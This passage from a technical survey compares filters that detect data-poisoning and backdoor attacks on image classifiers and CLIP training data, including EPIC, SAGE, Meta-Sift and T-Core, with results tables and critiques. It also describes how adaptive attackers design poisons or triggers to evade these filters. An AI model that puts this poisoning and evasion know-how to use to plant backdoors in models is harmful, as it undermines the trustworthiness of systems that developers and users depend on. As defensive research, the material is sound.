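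They then repeated the plots using only the poisons that worked, which they call real poisons, and most of the overlap disappeared. They conclude that the poisons their filter misses are failed poisons, which do not affect the trained model. Many of the feature collision poisons had failed, but almost all of the gradient matching poisons worked.

This conclusion is plausible, since with a frozen encoder, poisons that remain among the ships should tend to be harmless.

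The plots do not establish the stronger claim that every missed poison is harmless. If every one were, no attack would survive the filter, but about one in 27 did. De Gaspari and colleagues also do not explain how they decided whether an individual poison was real. In bullseye polytope, the poisons work as a group, so a few that remain after filtering may fail only because the others are gone. A fairer test would be to train one model on some missed poisons and another on the same number of detected ones, but the researchers do not report one.

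The plots also measure distance from the ships, which De Gaspari and colleagues themselves consider an unreliable sign of poisoning. To address this, a second set of plots shows the characteristic vectors of clean ships, clean frogs and real poisons projected together. The gradient matching poisons formed a cluster that covered the frogs almost exactly.

The feature collision poisons were more scattered, and some formed small groups far from the frogs. The plots included only real poisons, so some apparently worked without coming close to the frogs in this space. That weakens the claim that every successful attack must converge on the target class at every depth of the network. However, a projection can distort distances, so the plots are weaker evidence than the filtering results.

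Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found separate evidence that poisons differ in their effect. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, they tried different combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest subset that made an attack succeed. About 8% of the poisons were enough when they trained a network from scratch, but the attack needed about 90% in transfer learning.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions. When the victim trains the whole network, a poison has to match a gradient with an entry for every weight, which a small change to the pixels rarely achieves. With a frozen encoder, the poison has far fewer numbers to match. Failed poisons should therefore be less common in transfer learning, the only setting in which characteristic vectors work.

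### EPIC and isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), which removes examples during training instead of beforehand. It looks for examples whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class.

Full gradients are very long, so EPIC uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. For a linear head with weight matrix $W$, this is

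$$g_i=W^\top(p_i-y_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities that the head gives to example $i$, and $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. When the head classifies a clean ship confidently, $p_i$ is close to $y_i$ and the gradient is close to zero. As training proceeds, the clean ships therefore gather into large groups.

According to Yang and colleagues, an effective poison moves away from the ships and towards the gradient that the target frog would have if it were labelled "ship". Each poison starts from a different ship and takes a different path, so the poisons are also far from one another.

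EPIC finds such points with medoids, which are real examples chosen to represent the others. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, it repeats these steps:

1. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids so that the distances from all examples to their nearest medoid add up to as little as possible. An exact solution would take too long, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always the one that helps most.
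2. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
3. Remove each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.
4. Continue training on the remaining data until the next round.

Suppose the ship class has 50 images and EPIC chooses five medoids. If four of them lie among ordinary ships and the fifth is a poisoned image far from everything else, EPIC removes the poisoned image. It would also remove an isolated clean image. In transfer learning, EPIC repeats this process after every pass through the data.

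In their own tests, Yang and colleagues found that EPIC caused almost no loss of accuracy. It reduced the success rate of the Bullseye polytope attack from 86% of trials to 1%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 94.7% to 94.8%.

De Gaspari and colleagues got a very different result when they tested EPIC with ResNet-18 and 500 fine-tuning images. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 74% when the medoids made up 10% or 20% of the data. At 30%, accuracy was between 16% and 33%, compared with 10% for guessing. Characteristic vectors let 1% to 6% of the attacks through on the same encoder but kept accuracy at about 89.4%.

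De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fine-tuning data. They used 500 images that were new to the encoder, while Yang and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which the encoder had already learned from. De Gaspari and colleagues also ran EPIC with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm used in the original tests. Accuracy was low with both, so the choice of training algorithm does not explain the difference.

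An independent test on a large fine-tuning set supports this account. Han and colleagues ran EPIC on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 500 poisons. EPIC removed around 9,200 images, or 18% of the data, but accuracy stayed at about 94.6% because more than 40,000 images remained.

The size of the dataset probably does not fully explain the 74% accuracy, however. Removing 18% of 500 images would leave about 410, which should be enough for much higher accuracy with a good encoder. EPIC must have removed a larger share of the small dataset, or a much larger share of some classes than of others. De Gaspari and colleagues do not report how many images it removed.

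The published algorithm could remove a small class entirely, because the number of medoids stays fixed while the class shrinks. With 15 medoids in a class of 50, each round can remove up to 15 images. Once only 15 are left, every image is its own medoid, and the next round removes them all. This would fit the collapse at the 30% setting, though the code used in the experiments may have handled small classes differently.

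Yang and colleagues also prove that the training loss falls almost as it would on the full data if the removed examples contribute little to the total gradient. This condition is harder to meet in a dataset of 500 images than in one of 50,000, because each image's share of the gradient is on average a hundred times as large.

Both results can therefore be correct. The test by De Gaspari and colleagues is closer to the situation of a developer with a few hundred images, but the same team proposed the competing filter, and nobody appears to have repeated the test.

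Han and colleagues' tests also provide some support for the idea of failed poisons. When they trained networks from scratch on gradient matching poisons, EPIC removed about 20,000 images but only about 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%, even though more than 400 poisons remained. Either the 58 included most of the effective poisons, or the loss of so much clean data disrupted the attack.

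### From CINIC-10 to CIFAR-10

In the tests so far, the encoder and the head learned from the same collection of photographs. De Gaspari and colleagues acknowledge that this does not represent real transfer learning, where the two datasets usually differ. They therefore ran a second test with an encoder trained on CINIC-10. This collection of 270,000 images combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from ImageNet and has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

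They trained a ResNet-18 on one third of CINIC-10 and fine-tuned it on 500 CIFAR-10 images from another third, again 50 per class. They kept ship as the base class, frog as the target class, and the number of target images at 30. The table compares attack success rates for the two ResNet-18 encoders at a 14% poison budget. The EPIC results are for the version with 10% medoids and stochastic gradient descent.

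| Filter | Feature collision: CIFAR-10 encoder | CINIC-10 encoder | Bullseye polytope: CIFAR-10 encoder | CINIC-10 encoder | Gradient matching: CIFAR-10 encoder | CINIC-10 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic vectors | 1.2% | 0% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Deep k-NN | 16.0% | 27.8% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 3.6% | 2.2% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
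| EPIC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Characteristic vectors did as well with the new encoder as with the old one. Accuracy was between 87.5% and 87.7%, compared with 87.8% for clean training. EPIC again stopped every attack, but accuracy fell to between 70% and 72%.

De Gaspari and colleagues also varied the poison budget, with the perturbation budget fixed at 20/255. Characteristic vectors kept the attacks' success rate low throughout, while Deep k-NN failed as the number of poisons grew. With spectral signatures, the two stronger attacks became less successful once the poison budget passed about 8%. De Gaspari and colleagues explain that the filter was then discarding so much data that it reduced both the attacks' success and the model's ordinary accuracy.

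The CINIC-10 test shows that the filter tolerates a small change in the source of the images, but it does not test whether the filter works on classes that the encoder has never learned. The CINIC-10 encoder had trained on thousands of labelled images of ships and frogs, so it had already learned to separate the two classes whose centroids the filter compares. A developer who adapts a general image network to classify types of machine part, for example, does not have this advantage.

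Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to that situation. It trains encoders on CIFAR-100 and fine-tunes them on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. They found that most attacks became weaker after the change of dataset. However, when Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of cars from a separate dataset, bullseye polytope still succeeded 51% of the time, even though the victim retrained the whole network. De Gaspari and colleagues did not test their filter in either setting.

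### One pair of classes, and attackers unaware of the filter

Every attack in these experiments tried to make the classifier label a frog as a ship. Attack success depends on the classes, so Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend drawing them at random for each trial. The choice of classes could matter even more for this filter. Ships and frogs look very different, so their centroids should be far apart. Cats and dogs share colours, textures and backgrounds, so an altered cat might have to move only a short distance in feature space to affect the classification of a dog. The accuracy figures are broader evidence because they cover all ten classes.

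The images were also all only 32 by 32 pixels, and the smallest perturbation budget tested, 10/255, was above the benchmark's standard of 8/255. A smaller budget would weaken the poisons but also keep them closer to the ships, where the filter is less likely to remove them. The tests don't show which effect would be larger.

Most importantly, De Gaspari and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the encoder, but they ran only standard attacks, which were not designed to account for characteristic vectors. They did not measure how often an attack still works when it also keeps the poisons' channel statistics close to those of ships.

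No independent test of characteristic vectors appears to have been published. The university's record of the paper by De Gaspari and colleagues lists seven citations in Scopus. In October 2026, Han and colleagues compared their method with seven other defences, including Deep k-NN and EPIC but not characteristic vectors. Anyone who repeats the experiments would have to guess the weights in the distance formula, which are unpublished.

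## Comparing examples with a small verified or trusted set

A defender who already knew a few clean and a few poisoned images could use them to choose settings, such as the weights in the characteristic-vector distance, or could compare the rest of the training data with them directly. Han and colleagues take the second approach in their filter, SAGE (Similarity-based Approach for Ground-truth-driven Exclusion). They assume somebody has checked 22 images from the suspect CIFAR-10 dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons from the base class.

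Other defences that rely on trusted data use only clean examples, usually 100 to 10,000 of them. Han and colleagues argue that clean examples show only what normal data look like, so the defence has to treat every unusual image as suspect. Known poisoned examples also show which part of feature space the attack occupies.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier on 256 features, because many boundaries would separate the two poisons from the 20 clean images perfectly and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. SAGE therefore takes a vote among the verified images instead of fitting weights to them.

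### The vote

Let $z_i$ be the features of a training image, $z_j$ the features of a verified image, and $g_j$ its status, 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their features. The image's score is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)},$$

where both sums run over the 22 verified images. The score is the share of the vote that goes to the poisons, and SAGE removes the image if it is at least 0.5. The scale $\tau$ sets how strongly the vote favours the most similar images.

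The table shows three votes calculated with invented similarities and $\tau=13$. The two verified poisons are altered ships near the target frog, so the two frogs are the verified clean images most similar to them.

| Image | Similarity to the 2 poisons | To the 2 clean frogs | To the other 18 clean images | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another poison | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.93 | Removed |
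| Ordinary frog | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Kept |
| Frog much like the target | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | Removed |

In the top row, each frog's vote has $\exp(13\times(0.7-0.9))=0.074$ times the weight of a poison's vote, and each of the other 18 votes has about 0.0001 times the weight, so the score is $2/(2+0.149+0.002)=0.93$.

SAGE removes the frog in the bottom row because the formula does not include class labels. Both verified poisons are labeled "ship", so a defender who was sure there was only a single clean-label attack could keep every image with another label. Han and colleagues leave labels out in case an attacker has changed them.

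The result depends heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau=3.5$, the 18 dissimilar images have more influence, the score in the top row falls to 0.44, and SAGE keeps the poison. SAGE learns $\tau$ while training its encoder. Han and colleagues report a value of about 13 in one comparison and 3.5 in another, although both values appear to be for the same encoder.

### An encoder trained for similarity

Training an ordinary classifier makes classes separable by flat boundaries but doesn't necessarily put similar images close together. Han and colleagues therefore train a ResNet-18 from scratch with the voting rule that SAGE later uses. They train it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and shares no images with CIFAR-10.

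Each training step uses 800 images, divided into four groups with two images from every class. Each group of 200 takes a turn as the reference set, and the encoder predicts the classes of the other 600 images from their similarity to it. The prediction is the weighted average in the formula above, with the reference images' class labels in place of $g_j$. Training adjusts both the encoder and $\tau$ to reduce the prediction error. Afterwards the defender freezes the encoder. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring 50,000 images took four minutes.

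This is a harder test than De Gaspari and colleagues' experiments, in which the encoder had already been trained on the classes. The attacker also designed most of the triggerless poisons against the victim's encoder, which is different from SAGE's. The poisons therefore need not lie next to the target frog in SAGE's feature space, but they do have to lie near one another.

### Attack success after filtering

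Han and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. For each attack at each perturbation budget (8/255, 16/255 and 22/255), they ran 20 trials, each with a different pair of base and target images. After SAGE filtered the data, feature collision and bullseye polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in 0% to 5% of trials. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average.

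Bullseye polytope almost always succeeded without a filter, so this is a large effect. Zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Pooling the three budgets gives 60 trials and lowers that limit to about 5%. Deep k-NN, which needs no verified images, kept bullseye polytope's success rate between 0% and 20%.

The gradient matching results are harder to interpret. At 8/255, Deep k-NN removed about 205 images, only 19 of them poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the training images should not lower accuracy by five points. Han and colleagues may have trained the filtered and unfiltered models with different settings, in which case filtering did not cause all of the drop in attack success. SAGE's accuracy was also about 90%, which raises the same doubt about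 its results. In the transfer-learning trials, SAGE's accuracy was between 92.6% and 94.3%, compared with about 94.6% without a filter.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE lowered the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 30% to 10% without loss of accuracy, although it found only about half of the poisons. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so checking two clean images per class would mean checking 400. Han and colleagues do not report the size of the verified set they used on this dataset.

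They also tested four clean-label backdoors, each of which altered 10% of the images in one class. One was Narcissus, and the other three came from Wicked Oddities, a method that carefully chooses which images get a fixed trigger. The table compares SAGE with FLARE, the filter that clusters unusual responses from every layer.

| Backdoor | No filter: attack success rate | SAGE: attack success rate | Test accuracy | FLARE: attack success rate | Test accuracy |
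|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 7.2% | 49.4% |

FLARE stopped more of the attacks but made the model nearly useless. It was originally tested with 10% of the dataset poisoned. Here only 1% was poisoned, and the more stable of FLARE's two clusters may have consisted largely of clean images.

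SAGE preserved accuracy, but the backdoor still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images, which is a serious problem because an attacker can try again with another image. SAGE's encoder has never learned the triggers, so it probably places marked ships near ordinary ones, and the verified poisons and verified ships then have similar votes. Activation clustering and SPECTRE did slightly better than SAGE against Narcissus but lost some accuracy, and they did worse against the other three attacks.

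### Why the clean examples should cover every class

Han and colleagues also varied how they chose the clean images. When they took a fixed number from each class, two verified poisons were enough for SAGE to find most of the others at 8/255. When they drew clean images at random from the whole dataset, SAGE needed about five. The choice had a larger effect on how many clean images SAGE removed by mistake, about 180 to 220 with balanced classes and 1,500 to 2,200 with random sampling.

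Twenty clean images drawn at random from ten equally sized classes miss at least one class about 79% of the time. If they include no frogs, a clean frog image has no close match among them, and the vote may label it as poisoned simply because the verified poisons lie in the same part of feature space.

Han and colleagues conclude that how clean examples are spread across classes matters more than the number of verified examples. Their comparison varies the number of poisons and how they chose the clean images, so it is weaker evidence about how many clean images a defender needs. They also lost fewer clean images with balanced classes than in their main experiments, where SAGE removed about 350 to 500 at the same perturbation budget.

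### Attackers who plan for the vote

Han and colleagues discuss attackers who know about SAGE but do not test such an attack. An attacker could alter each poison so that its encoder features are less similar to those of other poisons or more similar to those of clean images. Doing this directly would require the encoder's weights, which a defender can keep private, and even with the weights the attacker would not know which images the defender would check.

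Neither obstacle helps against an attacker who makes the poisons more varied, because the verified poisons then no longer represent the others, whatever the defender keeps secret. Han and colleagues expect that each poison would become less effective, but nobody has measured by how much. Bullseye polytope seems well suited to making varied poisons because it constrains only their average. If two attackers poisoned the same dataset and both verified poisons came from one of them, SAGE could also miss most of the other's poisons, even if neither attacker had planned to evade it.

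Another limit is that the encoder was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs. Han and colleagues warn that it may work less well on medical images.

### Who could supply verified poisons

Han and colleagues answer that data forensics, incident response, and inspection by experts or crowds all turn up examples of both kinds, and that existing defences use only one kind. They also cite evidence from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) that ordinary inspection is poor at recognising clean-label poisons. Some of the *META-SIFT* team also designed Narcissus.

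In one study, 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies looked for poisons made by 16 attacks. Each inspector examined 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The inspectors missed 8% of the poisons with only a wrong label, 11% of those with both a changed image and a wrong label, and more than 86% of those with only a changed image. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images.

In a dataset with 1% clean-label poisons, an inspector with these error rates would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two poisons, and would wrongly flag more than 120 clean images. An expert who could trace a suspect image to its source and compare it with the original should do much better. Finding two poisons is also harder when there are few in the dataset. Two verified poisons were 0.4% of all the poisons in Han and colleagues' experiments, but would be 40% in the usual ship and frog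 example.

Starting from a known failure is more promising. After a deployed model misclassifies a frog as a ship, for example, a developer can look for the training images that caused the mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes several methods for doing this, one of which repeatedly clusters the training data and discards the clusters that did not contribute to the mistake. It also found that two of the methods worked less well when the training data were unbalanced.

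*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, and needs as few as one affected test example. This method can supply poisoned training examples only after an attack has succeeded and someone has noticed it. SAGE would then help clean the dataset for retraining but could not have protected the original model.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) likewise expect developers to discover some manipulated data after training, through internal monitoring, other defences or tip-offs. A developer could also check a random sample thoroughly. Goel and colleagues warn that finding the rest of the manipulated data from a few known cases may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle and the data have many dimensions.

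Their experiments also manipulated 1% of a training set, either with a BadNets backdoor or by swapping labels between two classes. Removing 80% of the manipulated images and retraining was not enough to undo the damage. SAGE did far better against triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, probably because all 500 poisons in a trial belonged to one attack and were close together.

### When the trusted images include poisons

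Many defences assume that the trusted set contains no poisons, so Zeng and colleagues took five such defences, added some poisoned or mislabelled images to the trusted set, and measured the effect.

| Defence and purpose | Trusted images | Bad images among them | Measure | With a clean set | With the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 100 | 1 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
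| MNTD: recognise backdoored models | 1,000 | 10 | Ranking score (50% is guessing) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: remove a model's backdoor | 1,000 | 8 | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a model's backdoor | 1,000 | 30 | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 100 | 20 | Test accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline with less than 1% contamination, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. The table only partly supports it. About 1% contamination severely weakened the frequency detector, MNTD and I-BAU, but the level used was 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net.

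SAGE also assumes that none of its clean examples are poisoned, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if some are. The worked vote gives a rough idea. If one of the images marked clean is a poison with a similarity of 0.9, the score in the top row falls from 0.93 to 0.63, and SAGE still removes the image in that row. With two such mistakes, the score falls to 0.48 and SAGE keeps the image. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10% of the base class was poisoned. If an inspector who could not recognise poisons picked two images from that class at random, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was poisoned and a 1% chance that both were.

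### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own solution, Meta-Sift, tries to find a clean set automatically within the suspect data. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the division of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part, $B$, do as badly as possible on the rest:

$$\max_B\ \sum_{i\notin B}\mathcal L\big(\theta^*(B),z_i\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{j\in B}\mathcal L(\theta,z_j).$$

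Here $z_i$ is an image with its label. The part $B$ must contain at least half of the data, because the method assumes that most images are clean.

Trying every way of dividing the images would take far too long, so Meta-Sift uses a small network to give each image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its current loss. Several independently trained models then score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. The images with the highest average weights form the trusted set.

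In 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images, 100 per class, none of them poisoned. Five simpler methods were unreliable, and several did worse than choosing at random. Against the Narcissus attack, one of them, which chose the images nearest to a reconstructed class centre, chose only poisoned images for the attacked class.

Meta-Sift's trusted set also worked for other defences. On a traffic-sign dataset with a BadNets backdoor, the defence I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.7% with Meta-Sift's images and 12.6% with images known to be clean, but left it at 96.6% with images drawn at random from the poisoned data.

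Meta-Sift is less reliable when it selects more data. Against Narcissus on the traffic signs, its precision stayed high only up to about 5% of the data. Han and colleagues instead used it to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked images and kept the rest, and 15% to 60% of the triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded. This is weak evidence against Meta-Sift, because a ranking can be accurate at the top without putting most of the poisons at the bottom. With a frozen encoder, Zhang and colleagues used Meta-Sift as intended and found that the data it selected included poisons from simple backdoors such as BadNets.

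### Images that stay in place from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, topological invariance sifting, which also needs no verified examples. When the encoder is frozen, no single layer reliably separates backdoored images from clean ones, so the method looks for images whose position relative to the others stays the same across several layers.

The defender trains a head on the suspect data, poisons included, and records every image's outputs at several of the later layers. For each class they then apply two rules:

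1. At each layer, divide the class into clusters of densely packed images. Keep only the images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer.
2. For each remaining image $x$, find its $m$ nearest neighbours in the whole dataset at each layer. Count the neighbours that appear at all $L$ layers and have the same label as $x$:

$$s(x)=\big|N_x^1\cap N_x^2\cap\dots\cap N_x^L\cap D_k\big|.$$

Here $N_x^l$ is the set of neighbours of $x$ at layer $l$, and $D_k$ is the set of images with the same label as $x$. If an image's four nearest neighbours are A, B, C and D at one layer, A, B, C and E at the next, and A, B, D and E at the last, only A and B appear at all three layers. If both have the same label as the image, its score is 2. The defender keeps the highest-scoring 1% of each class.

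Zhang and colleagues tested this selection on five datasets with a range of backdoors, some of which also affected the encoder, and with poisons making up 10% to 30% of the attacked class. The selection contained no poisons in 212 of 225 settings. For comparison, in CIFAR-10 with 20% poisons, a random 1% of the attacked class would be 62 images, about 12 of them poisoned. Most of the failures came from SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers often show parts of neighbouring digits.

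### From a clean seed to a trained model

A 1% selection is too small for training, so Zhang and colleagues use it as a seed. They train the head on the other images as usual and, at the same time, on seed images with deliberately wrong labels. The wrong labels disrupt what the head has learned about ordinary images but leave the link between trigger and label largely intact. With a frozen encoder, the images with the lowest loss are still a mix of clean and poisoned, but those with the highest loss are almost all clean. The defender adds the high-loss images to the seed and repeats the process.

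When Zhang and colleagues expanded a trusted set to 20% of CIFAR-10, or 10,000 images, it contained at most seven poisoned images in any of seven attacks. At 50%, it contained as many as 387, so they stop expanding the set at 20%.

The full framework, T-Core, also allows for a tampered encoder. It first disrupts the encoder's normalisation layers so that accuracy falls, then uses the trusted images to find which channels help most to restore accuracy. It resets the least useful 10% of channels and retrains them together with a new head. As training continues, the defender adds images that the model classifies easily, and later those that remain hard to learn, because backdoor poisons are usually easy to learn. Training ends with 90% of the dataset in use.

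This reduced most attacks' success rates to below 10%, and the whole process took about 18 minutes on CIFAR-10. The results depend heavily on the stopping point. Without a defence, a Blended backdoor succeeded 89% of the time. Stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 poisons and reduced the success rate to 6%, while stopping at 95% let in 88 poisons and reduced it only to 79%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the sifting method and has the encoder and the dataset. This attacker designs a trigger that moves images towards the average position of the seed images at several layers. With changes of up to 12/255, at most four poisons entered the seed, but the final attack success rate still rose to 21%. At 16/255, 38 poisons entered and the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

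All of these tests used backdoors, so they do not show how the method would handle a triggerless attack. The method also needs a fairly large dataset. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, accuracy fell from 76% to 65% in one test. In a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, 1% of a class is half an image, so the defender would have to trust a much larger share of the data from the start.

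## Filtering image data with general-purpose encoders

The filters described so far take their features from fairly small networks trained on the suspect data or on similar photographs. A defender can also download a large general-purpose encoder. Many of these encoders are trained with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels from a task constructed from the images themselves, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph.

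A self-supervised network trains without labels, so a poisoned image's false label cannot affect its features, and a frog image stamped with a backdoor trigger can stay near other frog images in feature space. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports that poisoned images cluster together in a supervised network's feature space but spread across different areas in a self-supervised network's. Self-supervised features can therefore provide an independent check on the label.

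A strong encoder can also weaken the attack before any filtering. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained an ordinary linear head on frozen features from DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder. The BadNets backdoor succeeded 5% of the time and the Blended backdoor 18%, compared with 100% and 98% when they trained a whole network. But on CIFAR-100, both attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time with the frozen encoder.

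### Images and captions in one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) learns from images and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a photograph of a frog and the words "a photo of a frog" can be close together in a single feature space.

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. If $z_j^x$ and $z_j^t$ are the features of the $j$-th image and its caption, the loss for the images is

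$$-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_j^t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau\big)} .$$

The loss is small when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP averages this loss with the corresponding loss for the captions. The training therefore optimizes similarity directly, which is also what Han and colleagues trained their own encoder to do in SAGE.

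A trained CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a ship", and CLIP turns the image's similarities to these captions into probabilities.

### Local outliers in CLIP's own training data

CLIP usually trains on image-caption pairs collected from the web, which an attacker can poison. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and changes their captions to one such as "a photo of a banana". Earlier work had shown that poisoning 0.01% of the pairs could be enough to plant a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that such rare poisons are easy to detect because they have few close neighbours.

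The defender first trains CLIP on the suspect data, poisons included. They then compare each image's features with those of a random sample of 2,048 pairs and measure $d_k(q)$, the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$. The simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours $o$:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in S_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} .$$

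Here $S_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. If the image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away and each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is 0.3 away, the score is 3. An image in a region of even density scores about 1. The calculation does not use labels.

Rare poisons score highly because they share the learned features of the trigger and cluster together far from the clean images. At a poison budget of 0.01%, a sample of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison's 16 nearest neighbours in the sample are almost certainly distant clean images.

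A ratio of distances can understate a difference in density. In a region where the points spread out in $m$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^m$. An image whose neighbours are 1.2 times as far away as usual is in a region 1.44 times sparser if $m=2$, but 38 times sparser if $m=20$. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) corrects for this by estimating the local dimension $m(o)$ around each neighbour:

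$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in S_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m(o)} .$$

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. They trained CLIP models with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives DAO's ranking score, the chance that a random poison scores higher than a random clean image. It also gives the attack success rate for ResNet-50 before and after they removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and trained a new model.

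| Attack | Ranking score, ResNet-50 | Ranking score, vision transformer | Attack success before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, changed captions | 99.9% | 95.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, original captions (clean-label) | 97.1% | 70.8% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Blended pattern | 99.9% | 84.5% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 99.6% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, several attacker's labels | 98.8% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
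| One image with many wrong captions | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100% | 0% |

Removing so much data changed zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by at most one point from its baseline of about 17%. Many high-scoring pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

The dimension correction brought no clear benefit. DAO and SLOF differed by at most 0.04 points with ResNet-50, and with the vision transformer, SLOF did better than DAO on eight of ten attacks. The plain distance to the 16th neighbour did better than both on five of the ten. All the scores were less reliable with the vision transformer, so Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 even when the final model will use another encoder.

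Removing clean-label poisons also discards more clean data than one would expect from the ranking scores. With ResNet-50, SLOF flags 0.25% of the clean pairs, or about 5,700, when it catches 95% of the ordinary patch poisons. To catch the same share of clean-label patch poisons, it flags 11% of the clean pairs, or roughly a quarter of a million.

As with Deep k-NN, the best $k$ depends on the number of poisons. With $k=16$, SLOF's ranking score was 99.9% at a 5% poison budget, so it does not fail as soon as a sample contains more than 16 poisons. At a 10% budget, the score fell to 63%. A sample then contains about 205 poisons, which can fill one another's neighbourhoods. Raising $k$ to 256 restored the score to almost 100%.

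*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisons in unusually dense neighbourhoods rather than sparse ones. It trains self-supervised encoders on images alone, with 1% of them poisoned (500 images in CIFAR-10). The two findings are compatible if DIFT searches for neighbours across the whole training set, where each poison has hundreds of others nearby. In a sample that contains only one of these poisons, its neighbourhood looks sparse. DIFT needs ten verified clean images per class to tell poisons from ordinary dense groups. With one common training method on CIFAR-10, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99% to 2%.

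Huang and colleagues score CC3M in less than 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That excludes the initial training run, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and training a new model on the filtered data, which takes about as long. Their encoder has already learned the trigger, so the results do not show that local outlier scores would work with a downloaded CLIP model.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and uses it to lower the poisons' outlier scores, and detection remained almost perfect. They did not test an attacker who can only alter data and designs poisons to blend in with clean images.

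### Labels with a low CLIP probability

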